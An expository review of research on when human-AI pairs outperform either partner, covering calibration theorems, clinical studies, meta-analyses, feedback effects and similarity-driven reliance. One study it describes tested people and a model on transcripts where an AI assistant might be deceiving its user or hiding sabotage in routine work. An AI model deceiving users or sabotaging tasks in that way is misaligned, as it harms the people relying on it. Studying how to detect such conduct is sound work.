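Steyvers and colleagues asked whether a mixed pair, one person and one program, did better than both two people and two programs. Synergy is a different test, which compares the mixed pair with its better member. By Steyvers and colleagues' test, a program less accurate than a person could still help more than a second person would.

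There is a limit to how weak the weaker partner can be. In their model, a partner's strength is how clearly the right category stands out from the noise. More correlation makes the mixed pair less accurate until the correlation reaches the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger one. At that ratio, the formula gives the pair the same accuracy as its stronger member. The same limit applied in the sales example, where a manager half as precise as the AI stopped helping at a correlation of 0.5.

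Two programs are harder for a mixed pair to beat, because they also gain some accuracy from being combined. Steyvers and colleagues based their predictions on correlations of 0.33 between a person and a program and 0.71 between two programs. By their formula, the person then needs at least about 72% of the program's strength for the mixed pair to win. If the person's and the program's errors were unrelated, about 41% would be enough.

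In the experiment, it also helped to know which partner was more likely to be right. On the most distorted photographs, a model given only the two partners' answers was right 63.6% of the time. Adding both partners' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%, although the partners' mistakes were the same. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, and measures a model's confidence by how predictable each text is to the model.

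In this experiment, software combined the answers using parameters learned from cases with known solutions. People who read an AI's advice seldom have such cases to learn from, so they have to use what they can see to judge how much to trust the advice.

### Why confidence does not settle who is right

An obvious way to settle disagreements is to follow the more confident partner. This sounds especially safe if both partners are calibrated, meaning that the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is not safe. An invented set of 100 cases shows what can go wrong:

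| Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Cases | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | yes |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | no |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | no |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | yes |

Both partners are calibrated. The person says 80% in 75 cases, of which 60 are "yes", and 40% in 25 cases, of which 10 are "yes". The same is true of the AI. Alone, each is right in 75 cases. If they follow whoever is more confident, they get all 30 disagreements wrong, along with the 10 cases where both say 40%, and are right in only 60. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 60. A person with a record of which answer was correct for each combination of the partners' answers could get all 100 right, by answering "yes" when the partners agree and "no" when they don't.

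The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate partner, a very low bar. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same partner, except that it can follow the other when that one is completely certain, because no further information could make a calibrated certainty wrong. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because a partner who is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right much less often in those where the other partner disagrees.

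This exception suggests a cautious way to work together, in which one partner decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. A doctor might follow the program's assessments of moles but overrule it when a photograph shows an ink stain instead.

Peng and colleagues identify two things that allow other methods to succeed. The first is independent errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. The second is a record of both partners' answers alongside the correct ones, from which the pair can learn whom to follow in which cases. Most systems that show a person an AI's probability provide neither. According to Peng and colleagues, even a person with no biases would find it hard to combine the two judgements well, and a review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that most experiments don't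 produce synergy.

The theorem is about the worst case, however. It shows that any rule other than simple deference will fail somewhere, but not how often real partners resemble the invented pair above. In that example, the partners were always wrong when they both thought "no" was likely, a pattern that is probably rare. The rule also uses only two numbers, whereas a clinician sees the patient too and may notice that the case is of a kind the program handles badly.

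### Disagreements in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, allow for such knowledge and ask only how disagreements end. They set two conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong.

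If the pair always keeps the answers both partners agree on, it achieves synergy exactly when it meets both conditions. This follows mainly from counting cases. When the partners disagree, the pair gains a case on the AI each time it rightly sides with the person and loses one each time it wrongly does so. It needs more gains than losses to beat the AI, and the same argument with the roles reversed applies to beating the person.

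In the melanoma study, the clinicians met the second condition but not the first. They switched to the program's answer 263 times and were right 199 times. Of the 242 times they kept a diagnosis that differed from the program's, they were right only 82 times.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last column shows the share of disagreements the clinicians had to settle correctly to match the better partner's accuracy, assuming they kept every answer they and the AI agreed on.

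| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Disagreements settled correctly | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
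| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |

The last three studies found synergy and the first four did not. All seven met the condition of algorithmic correction, but the first four lacked human correction. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in those four studies and slightly less accurate in the other three.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely too much on a strong AI, which weakens their efforts to correct it. The researchers' own counts don't fit this explanation well. Clinicians in the four studies without synergy overrode the AI too readily. They kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,339 times, but gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. When the AI is more accurate, the person is wrong in most disagreements, so someone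 who often insists on their own answer will usually be wrong to do so.

The right remedy depends on this difference. Campagner and colleagues recommend, among other things, interfaces that slow people down so that they don't accept advice automatically. This could help where people defer too much. But the clinicians in these four studies would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave, so they needed a better idea of when it was likely to be wrong.

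The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at a case twice. With ulcerative colitis, clinicians got 70 more cases right the second time, but 37 of that gain came from cases where the AI's answer matched their first one, so they can't have improved by following it. In the X-ray study, clinicians dropped 16 correct answers that matched the AI's and still did much better than either they or the AI had done alone, because they settled their disagreements with the AI so well.

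### Using an AI of unknown quality

People often have to use an AI before they know how good it is at the task. A scientist can get a language model's forecasts for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but may need years to find out which were right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a perfectly rational person should do in this position.

In the model, the person knows how good their own forecasts are and how those forecasts relate to the AI's, since the two are easy to compare. They don't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They look for a rule that uses the AI's forecast and is certain to do at least as well as ignoring it, for any level of AI quality they consider possible.

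Someone who knew the AI's quality could benefit from any new information it provided, even if its errors were strongly correlated with their own. Without that knowledge, the correlation is a serious problem. An unusually high AI forecast is evidence that the outcome will be high, which is a reason for the person to raise their own forecast. But if their errors tend to go together, it is also evidence that the person's forecast is too high, which is a reason to lower it. A person who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether to raise or lower their forecast. If the errors are negatively correlated, a high AI forecast suggests both that the outcome will be high and that the person's own forecast is too low, so they have two reasons to raise it.

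Byun and Wilder prove that adding some positive multiple of the AI's forecast is certain to help if, and only if,

γ < δ × (share of noise in the person's forecasts)

Here γ (gamma) is the largest possible covariance between the two partners' errors (how much the errors vary together), and δ (delta) is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, the AI needs only a minimum level of accuracy. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, in proportion.

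Suppose that the outcomes and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1, and that the person's forecasts alone have an average squared error of 0.40. In this model, noise makes up 40% of the variance in the person's forecasts. The person is sure only that the AI's forecasts have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the outcomes.

| Highest possible error correlation | Squared error the person can guarantee |
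|---|---|
| 0.47 or more | 0.40 (no better than ignoring the AI) |
| 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.36 |
| −0.24 | 0.31 |

So even a modest positive correlation removes most of the guaranteed benefit. At a correlation of 0.5, the AI may still help a good deal, but the person can't be sure of that in advance.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of real forecasts. The first set covered 181 questions about future events from the ForecastBench collection, all of which had expert human forecasts. The second covered 43 social science survey experiments, for which people had predicted how large the effects would be. They used GPT-5 for the first set and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the second, both models from 2025. The errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments.

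Yes-or-no events produce high correlations between forecasters' errors by themselves, so the first figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 and the experts thought almost identically. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about events that happen half the time, and their forecasts scatter independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate at 0.96. The social science figure is better evidence because those outcomes are sizes rather than yes or no.

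Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors differ more by changing its instructions. The table gives the error correlations for some of these attempts.

| Instruction to the AI | ForecastBench | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Make a forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from your first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
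| Reason differently from a human's written reasoning | 0.985 | – |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |

Asking the AI for different reasoning had almost no effect, and on ForecastBench its errors became slightly more like people's when it had to avoid a human's line of reasoning. Partners can evidently reason differently and still make the same mistakes. Only the contrarian instruction made a large difference. It was also the only instruction that turned a positive correlation negative in the 12 combinations of instruction and task that Byun and Wilder tested.

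The contrarian instruction told the AI to give an unreasonable prediction, in the opposite direction from most forecasters. On the social science experiments, this made the AI less accurate by itself, raising its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but more useful as a partner. Rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible cut their error from 0.0104 to 0.00524. Combining them with the AI's ordinary forecasts reduced the error to 0.00510, and combining them with its contrarian forecasts reduced it to 0.00490. That is about 6% lower than the rescaled human forecasts alone, a far smaller gain than the rescaling itself produced. A person who simply believed the contrarian forecasts would have done worse.

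On ForecastBench, the contrarian instruction only reduced the combined error from 0.154 to 0.153. But it cut the AI's own error from 0.451 to 0.216, which is strange because the instruction told the AI to be unreasonable. Forecasting 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25, while the human forecasts had an error of 0.514. Moving away from forecasts that bad is likely to help, so this result may depend heavily on the particular questions.

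A record of past cases, which Peng and colleagues recommend, could replace some of this guesswork, but it may not apply to new subjects. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on some topics and tested them on others. The weights from other topics worked about as well as weights fitted to the topic itself for experiments on agenda setting and transgender rights, but their squared error was about six times as large for experiments on immigration attitudes.

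## How often human-AI pairs beat the better partner

Partners who make different mistakes may do better together than either could alone. Most of what is known about how often this happens comes from two reviews by the same team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, released by Vaccaro and colleagues in October 2026, covers only generative AI. AI agents did most of the work for it, including finding studies, reading them and extracting the results, and they will continue to add new studies.

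Both reviews report Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
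| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

On average, pairs did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than the better partner alone (no synergy). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one.

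However, the pair beat the better partner in 140 (44%) of the 2024 review's 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks. Some of those leads must be luck, but results differed far more between experiments than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to pairs. Researchers identify the better partner from the same results they compare the pair against, so a partner that scored well by chance can raise the standard the pair has to meet.

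The 2026 figure for synergy is less certain than the one for augmentation. It is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers, including those who ran the Procter & Gamble study, didn't report how the AI did alone. Those who did may have studied unusual tasks or unusually good AI systems. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with outlying results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The two reviews' confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so the reviews don't show that generative AI has made synergy harder to achieve.

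In the 2024 review, the average rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, which looked hopeful. The later studies in *AutoAnalysis* don't continue that rise, although the two reviews chose their studies differently.

AI agents can make errors when they run a review. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, and a second AI from a different model family checked further samples. The second AI found no wrong numbers in the effect sizes from 30 papers. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes, so the second AI could have missed some of the first one's errors.

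### Who was stronger alone

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Pairs usually beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the more accurate partner (average g = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (average g = −0.54). About two thirds of the effect sizes came from experiments in which the AI was more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which each task used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The seven clinical studies described earlier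 fit this pattern, since the clinicians achieved synergy only where they were at least slightly more accurate than the AI.

It is less clear that people who are better than the AI also benefit from pairing when the AI is generative. For them, synergy means the pair beats the person alone. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. People who were already better than a generative AI therefore seem to have gained less from it than the stronger people in the earlier review gained from AI.

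Neither review can show that the partners' relative strength caused these differences, because no one assigned it at random. The tasks also differ in other ways. People can check a bird's markings, for example, but a fake review may contain nothing that shows whether it is fake. The average also varied with the kind of data, from 0.07 for images to −1.08 for numbers in the 2024 review. If people are stronger mostly on tasks with images, either their strength or the images could explain why the pairs succeeded. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same images with AI systems of different accuracy.

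How well people and the AI each performed alone also explains part of the pattern. People judging hotel reviews had to improve by 18 percentage points to match the AI, whereas those identifying birds outperformed it before they saw any advice.

### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, both partners tried to do the whole task. Only three experiments in the 2024 review gave them separate parts, decided in advance:

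- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI alone.
- An AI classified the images it was surer of than it expected a person to be, and passed the rest to people. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI alone.
- An AI drafted summaries of posts, which people edited. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

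The average was 0.22 in favour of synergy, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this could easily be chance. The 2026 review found better evidence that experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031).

These results don't establish cause either. Vaccaro and colleagues tested one feature of the experiments at a time, although many features occur together, and didn't correct for the number of tests. Researchers can only divide a task that has separable parts, and they are more likely to divide it when they already know which partner is good at which part. Dividing the work might help, or it might be more common in experiments that would have gone well anyway.

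### The measurement that is missing

If pairs are useful because the partners make different mistakes, pairs whose mistakes overlap less should achieve more synergy. The 2024 review can't be used to test this. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded many features of each experiment, such as the type of task, the kind of AI and whether participants were experts, but not how much the partners' errors overlapped. *AutoAnalysis* doesn't discuss such a measure either.

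Two partners' average accuracy is a poor guide to how far their errors overlap. Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person in 70, and that together they get 78. A meta-analysis would record the same three scores whether the person was right in 15 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong or in only one. But a pair with 15 needs a better way to settle disagreements, while in a pair with only one, the AI needs a different partner.

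The negative averages are therefore weak evidence against complementary strengths. Pairs usually fail to beat the better partner, but this could be because the partners are too alike or because people choose badly between their own answer and the AI's. Researchers would have to publish each partner's separate answer to every case to distinguish these explanations.

### Learning when to follow the AI

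People may also choose badly because they aren't told when they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review to see what participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers as they went along, which is called outcome feedback.

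Feedback gives people a record of when each partner is right, which a pair may need, according to Peng and colleagues' theorem. Without feedback, participants could work out whom to trust only from the cases themselves. Berger and colleagues compared the average synergy in studies with and without feedback, and their December 2025 estimates are in the next table. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if their statistical model is right.

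| Studies | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues found that synergy was 0.34 higher in studies with feedback, though the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) includes zero. The difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) when the AI explained its answers, and they found no evidence of a difference when it didn't.

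The best-supported figure in the table is the loss when people got explanations without feedback. For studies with feedback, both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or negative. Explanations may have made no difference on average in the 2024 review because they can help people who later find out whether the explanation was good, but mislead people who don't.

The evidence is limited, though. Only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations, and one of them, on product reviews and law-school admission questions, alone supplied 36 effect sizes. No study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks on which people do well. Only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed over time, so most of the averages can't show whether people learned.

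The 2025 title called human learning "crucial". An October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development made a milder claim in its headline, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. The estimates better support this description of learning as one factor among others.

Even if feedback works, it is often hard to get outside experiments. A dermatologist who removes a mole gets a lab result within days, but one who leaves it alone may never find out whether that was right. Dermatologists therefore learn a lot about the program's false alarms and very little about the melanomas it misses.

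### A success and a near-failure

Software can also settle disagreements, so nobody has to learn whom to trust. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a 2025 paper by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, tested this on 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors. The researchers had 40,762 answers from doctors, each listing one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. The doctors and the models never saw each other's answers.

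A program first converted the answers to standard medical terms, so that different names for the same disease would match. It then gave each diagnosis points based on the weight assigned to whoever proposed it. A first choice got the full weight, a second choice half, a third choice one third, and so on. The weights came from comparing everyone's answers with the correct ones in a fifth of the cases, and the researchers tested the method on the rest.

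Suppose a model with a weight of 0.6 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a doctor with a weight of 0.5 lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 0.6 points. The clot gets 0.3 from the model and 0.5 from the doctor, so it comes first with 0.8. The doctor's diagnosis beats the more reliable model's first choice because the model also listed the clot.

Individual doctors left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. The comparison favours the models a little, because they always gave five diagnoses and doctors could give as few as one. Adding a model to a doctor improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to one model or to all five together. Groups of doctors gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another doctor.

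The doctors' and models' errors differed enough to make this possible. When a model missed the right diagnosis, an individual doctor gave it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When a doctor missed it, the models gave it in 31% to 51% of cases.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had much less success. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science problems, long stories, facts to look up and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. More than 420 non-experts and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered them. The researchers dropped one source because the AI got nearly everything in it right, used 40% of the remaining questions to set up their method, and tested it on the other 952.

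The AI was right on 68.9% of these questions, and the most common human answer was right on 49.9%. The best way of combining them scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. A study of this size would detect a true gain that small only about 5% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the pair beat the AI.

The published percentages imply that the doctors' and models' mistakes overlapped by almost the same amount as those of the people and the AI in this study, although you might expect them to overlap less. For the medical study, the next table pairs one doctor with the most accurate of the five models. "Right" means that the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in the medical study, and that the answer was correct in the other study.

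| Who was right | Doctor and best model | People and GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41% | 41% |
| Only the AI | 25% | 28% |
| Only the human side | 10% | 9% |
| Neither | 24% | 22% |

In both studies, someone who always picked the right partner would have beaten the AI by 9 or 10 points. If people and AI had made errors independently, the margin would have been about 16 or 17 points, so they tended to get the same cases wrong. This overlap left the same room for improvement in both studies, so it can't explain why their results differed.

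A more likely reason is how the answers were combined. A list of five diagnoses can include both the doctor's suggestion and the model's, so the program often didn't need to decide which was right. The top diagnosis improved too, perhaps because the program could use second and third choices, as in the clot example. By contrast, Xu and colleagues had to choose one partner's answer.

They chose between the human and AI answers mainly by confidence, using the human answer when the AI seemed unsure. This rarely identified the questions where switching to the human answer would help, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. As a result, they used the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of questions. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. Yet some of the clearest differences between the partners also appeared there: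 people noticed social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI noticed technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

The two studies differ in other ways that may matter. Doctors know more about diagnosis than the general public does about graduate-level science, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might have given different results. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study could also use the internet and other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the "human" answers may have contained an AI's mistakes. The medical models are now very old, and a current model would probably leave doctors fewer errors to correct.

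### Combining answers and taking advice

A formula combines two answers that already exist. The doctors in the medical study had reached theirs without input from a model, so they couldn't adopt its mistakes. The formula also gave each partner a fixed weight, however persuasive an answer sounded.

A person who takes advice has to judge the case and the adviser at the same time, often without forming an independent opinion. Studies of reliance usually ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. But according to Berger and colleagues, participants saw the AI's output while they were deciding in 236 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 review, and answered alone first in 114. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in that review. Its negative average therefore mostly reflects how people perform when they take advice, and is weak evidence of how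 well a formula would have combined the same two partners' answers.

Xu and colleagues also tested AI advice on 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. Their individual accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without the advice and 37.7% for the AI alone.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly by itself. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the AI had got wrong, which could be due to chance. A pair has to improve on these questions to beat the AI. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

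Being more accurate didn't always make people more useful partners. Someone who always chose the better of the AI's answer and the most common answer among people who hadn't seen its suggestions would have got 53.3% of these questions right. With people who had seen the suggestions, the figure fell to 51.6%, even though their own answers were more accurate. When individual answers were used instead of the most common one, the figure rose from 49.7% without the suggestions to 53.0% with them, so the evidence that advice reduced the difference between the partners is mixed.

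Formulas are limited because they need solved cases to learn from, new weights whenever a new model replaces the old one, and answers that a program can compare. They also don't include what a doctor may notice about the patient. Whether people do better than a formula probably depends on how often they have such information and how often they overrule the AI without it.

Dividing a question between the partners avoids having to choose one of them, but someone still has to divide it sensibly. In another test on the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues had the AI break each question into smaller ones, answer those it had high confidence in and leave the rest to people. This helped with looking up facts and with long stories, but failed completely on the deception transcripts. Given a conversation about gardening in which the assistant might be acting deceptively, the AI wrote questions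 about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

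## Why people follow advice from an AI that resembles them

When a person makes the final decision, an AI that makes different mistakes from theirs can help only if they accept its corrections. If people trust only an AI that resembles them, they will tend to reject corrections from one that doesn't. Most of the evidence for this so far comes from asking people which system they would prefer. Other experiments have varied how closely an AI resembles its users and recorded whether they take its advice.

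### Human-like and opposite mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared programs that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Each of the 901 participants judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or predicted whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again.

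The researchers first had 305 of the participants judge 50 cases without help, to learn which cases people found hard. They then made artificial programs by reversing some of the right answers. A human-like program was wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, an opposite program was wrong on the cases people found easiest, and a third kind made its mistakes at random. Some programs were as accurate as a majority vote of the participants, which was right in 60% to 76% of cases depending on the task. The others were right in 84% of cases.

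The remaining 596 people each used one program for 50 cases, answering each case before and after they saw its advice. After each of the first 25 cases they learned the right answer, so they could see what kind of mistakes the program made. In the other 25 they got no feedback, but won or lost ten cents on each answer.

| Program's mistakes | Disagreed with the person's first answer, per 100 cases | Person switched to the program's answer, per 100 cases | Share of opposing advice taken |
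|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26 | 11 | 43% |
| Random | 44 | 14 | 31% |
| Opposite | 57 | 15 | 26% |

People were more willing to take advice that differed from their own answer when it came from a human-like program than when it came from an opposite one. They still changed more answers overall with the opposite programs, because advice from those programs differed from their answers more than twice as often.

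Participants also thought the human-like programs were more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the opposite ones, although both were equally accurate. But they rated the human-like programs about as useful and accurate as those with random mistakes. When judging usefulness and accuracy, people seem to have penalized programs for absurd mistakes without rewarding them for resemblance.

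The 43% figure may overstate how much people trusted the human-like programs. At the lower level of accuracy, such a program gave the answer that most people had given, so anyone it contradicted held a minority view and may already have been less sure of it.

People who used the opposite programs were slightly more accurate, though the difference was barely significant and came from an unplanned analysis. People who used human-like programs came closer to the best result that person and program could have reached together, but that best result was lower because the two made so many of the same mistakes.

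Similarity also increased over-reliance. Using a statistical model, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated that people whose first answer was right switched to wrong advice about 34% of the time with a human-like program and 12% with an opposite one. People took right advice about 47% of the time with a human-like program and 36% with an opposite one. The researchers say only that they found no evidence that similarity helps people tell good advice from bad. Their estimates suggest that people did this better with the opposite programs, probably because those programs were wrong on easy cases, where mistakes are easy to see.

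Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, found the same pattern with values. Participants decided dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, either alone or with an AI whose ethical preferences were similar to or different from theirs. The dissimilar AI affected decisions more overall, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds more often if it was the similar one. The effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations and didn't depend on whether people perceived the AI as similar. Because such dilemmas have no agreed right answer, this result doesn't show which AI helped people more.

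### Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

Another experiment avoids the problem of comparing different disagreements. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had 301 people make 30 speed-dating predictions with a program's help and never told them whether their predictions or the program's were right. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 predictions. Most people were right on 14 of these and wrong on 6.

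Three programs were each right in 14 of 20 cases, but they agreed with the majority at different rates. The first gave the majority's answer in all 20 cases. The second agreed in only 8, because it contradicted the majority in all 6 cases where the majority was wrong and in 6 where it was right. The third agreed in 14.

In the last ten cases, which people found hard, all three programs gave identical advice. People whose program had fully agreed with them followed this advice more than those whose program had agreed least. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched more often, by 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. They also followed the advice more when it was wrong, and believed their program was more accurate.

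A program's agreement with you can be reasonable evidence that it is accurate if you are usually right and its mistakes are unrelated to yours. Suppose you are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A program that is right 90% of the time will then agree with you in 74% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%. But if you are right only half the time, any program whose mistakes are unrelated to yours will agree with you in half the cases, however accurate it is. Agreement is misleading when you and the program have the same biases, and ignoring this is called correlation neglect.

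In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 cases that their program had been right in either 50% or 80% of those cases. People who were told 80% relied on the program more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference. If anything, people in the 80% group followed the program less when it had agreed with them more. This may have been chance, but Lu and Yin suggest that people whom an accurate program keeps contradicting may conclude that their own judgement is poor.

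People therefore seem to use agreement as a substitute for information about accuracy, which they often lack outside experiments.

A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people were in the cases where the program agreed or disagreed with them. When the program contradicted answers they felt sure of, people later relied on it less if it had otherwise agreed with them mostly on cases they were also sure about. If it had agreed mostly on cases they were unsure about, the contradictions made no clear difference. Lu and Yin suspect that people see disagreement with an answer they feel sure of as a sign that the program makes obvious mistakes, much as the Hanabi players objected to moves that looked senseless.

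### When similarity made little difference

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which agreement had much less effect. "Homophily" is the tendency to favour people like oneself. The 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested within three years. The program's prediction matched each participant's own first answer in nine, five or one of ten hard cases.

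In the next 15 cases, participants relied on the program about equally, however often it had agreed with them before. The one partial exception was among people who hadn't learned the outcomes of earlier cases. In hard cases, those whose program had agreed with them five times relied on it more than those whose program had agreed once, but nine agreements didn't increase reliance further. The researchers suggest that people may have seen a program that nearly always agreed with them as redundant.

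Two features of the experiment may explain why its result differs from Lu and Yin's first result. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement in cases where people were unsure, and agreement means less to people who doubt their own answers. They also told everyone that the program's probabilities were well calibrated, which gave participants another reason to trust it. But a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

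When people didn't know the outcomes, the AI's agreement did make them more confident in their own predictions. Going from one agreement to five raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. So an AI's agreement can affect how someone decides even when it doesn't make them trust the AI more.

In a third study, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) gave people an adviser with a different attitude to trying new things. They analysed 587 people playing a game with ten boxes, each of which gave a different average number of points. Players had 70 choices to earn as many points as possible. They could explore boxes they knew little about, or exploit what they knew by returning to one that had scored well.

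The advising algorithm scored each box by taking its expected payoff and adding the uncertainty about that payoff multiplied by a number, φ (phi). Suppose a familiar box has an expected payoff of 55 with an uncertainty of 3, and an untried box has an expected payoff of 50 with an uncertainty of 10. At φ = 0.4, the familiar box scores higher, 56.2 to 54, but at φ = 3.3, the untried box scores higher, 83 to 64.9. The algorithm would earn about the same with either value of φ if it played alone.

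Players chose the recommended box about 1.6 times as often with the least exploratory algorithm as with the most exploratory one. They followed the algorithm less when it explored more than they did, but not when it explored less. If they had wanted an adviser like themselves, they would have followed it less in both cases. After Bao and colleagues controlled for how often the recommendation changed, about four fifths of the apparent effect of dissimilarity disappeared.

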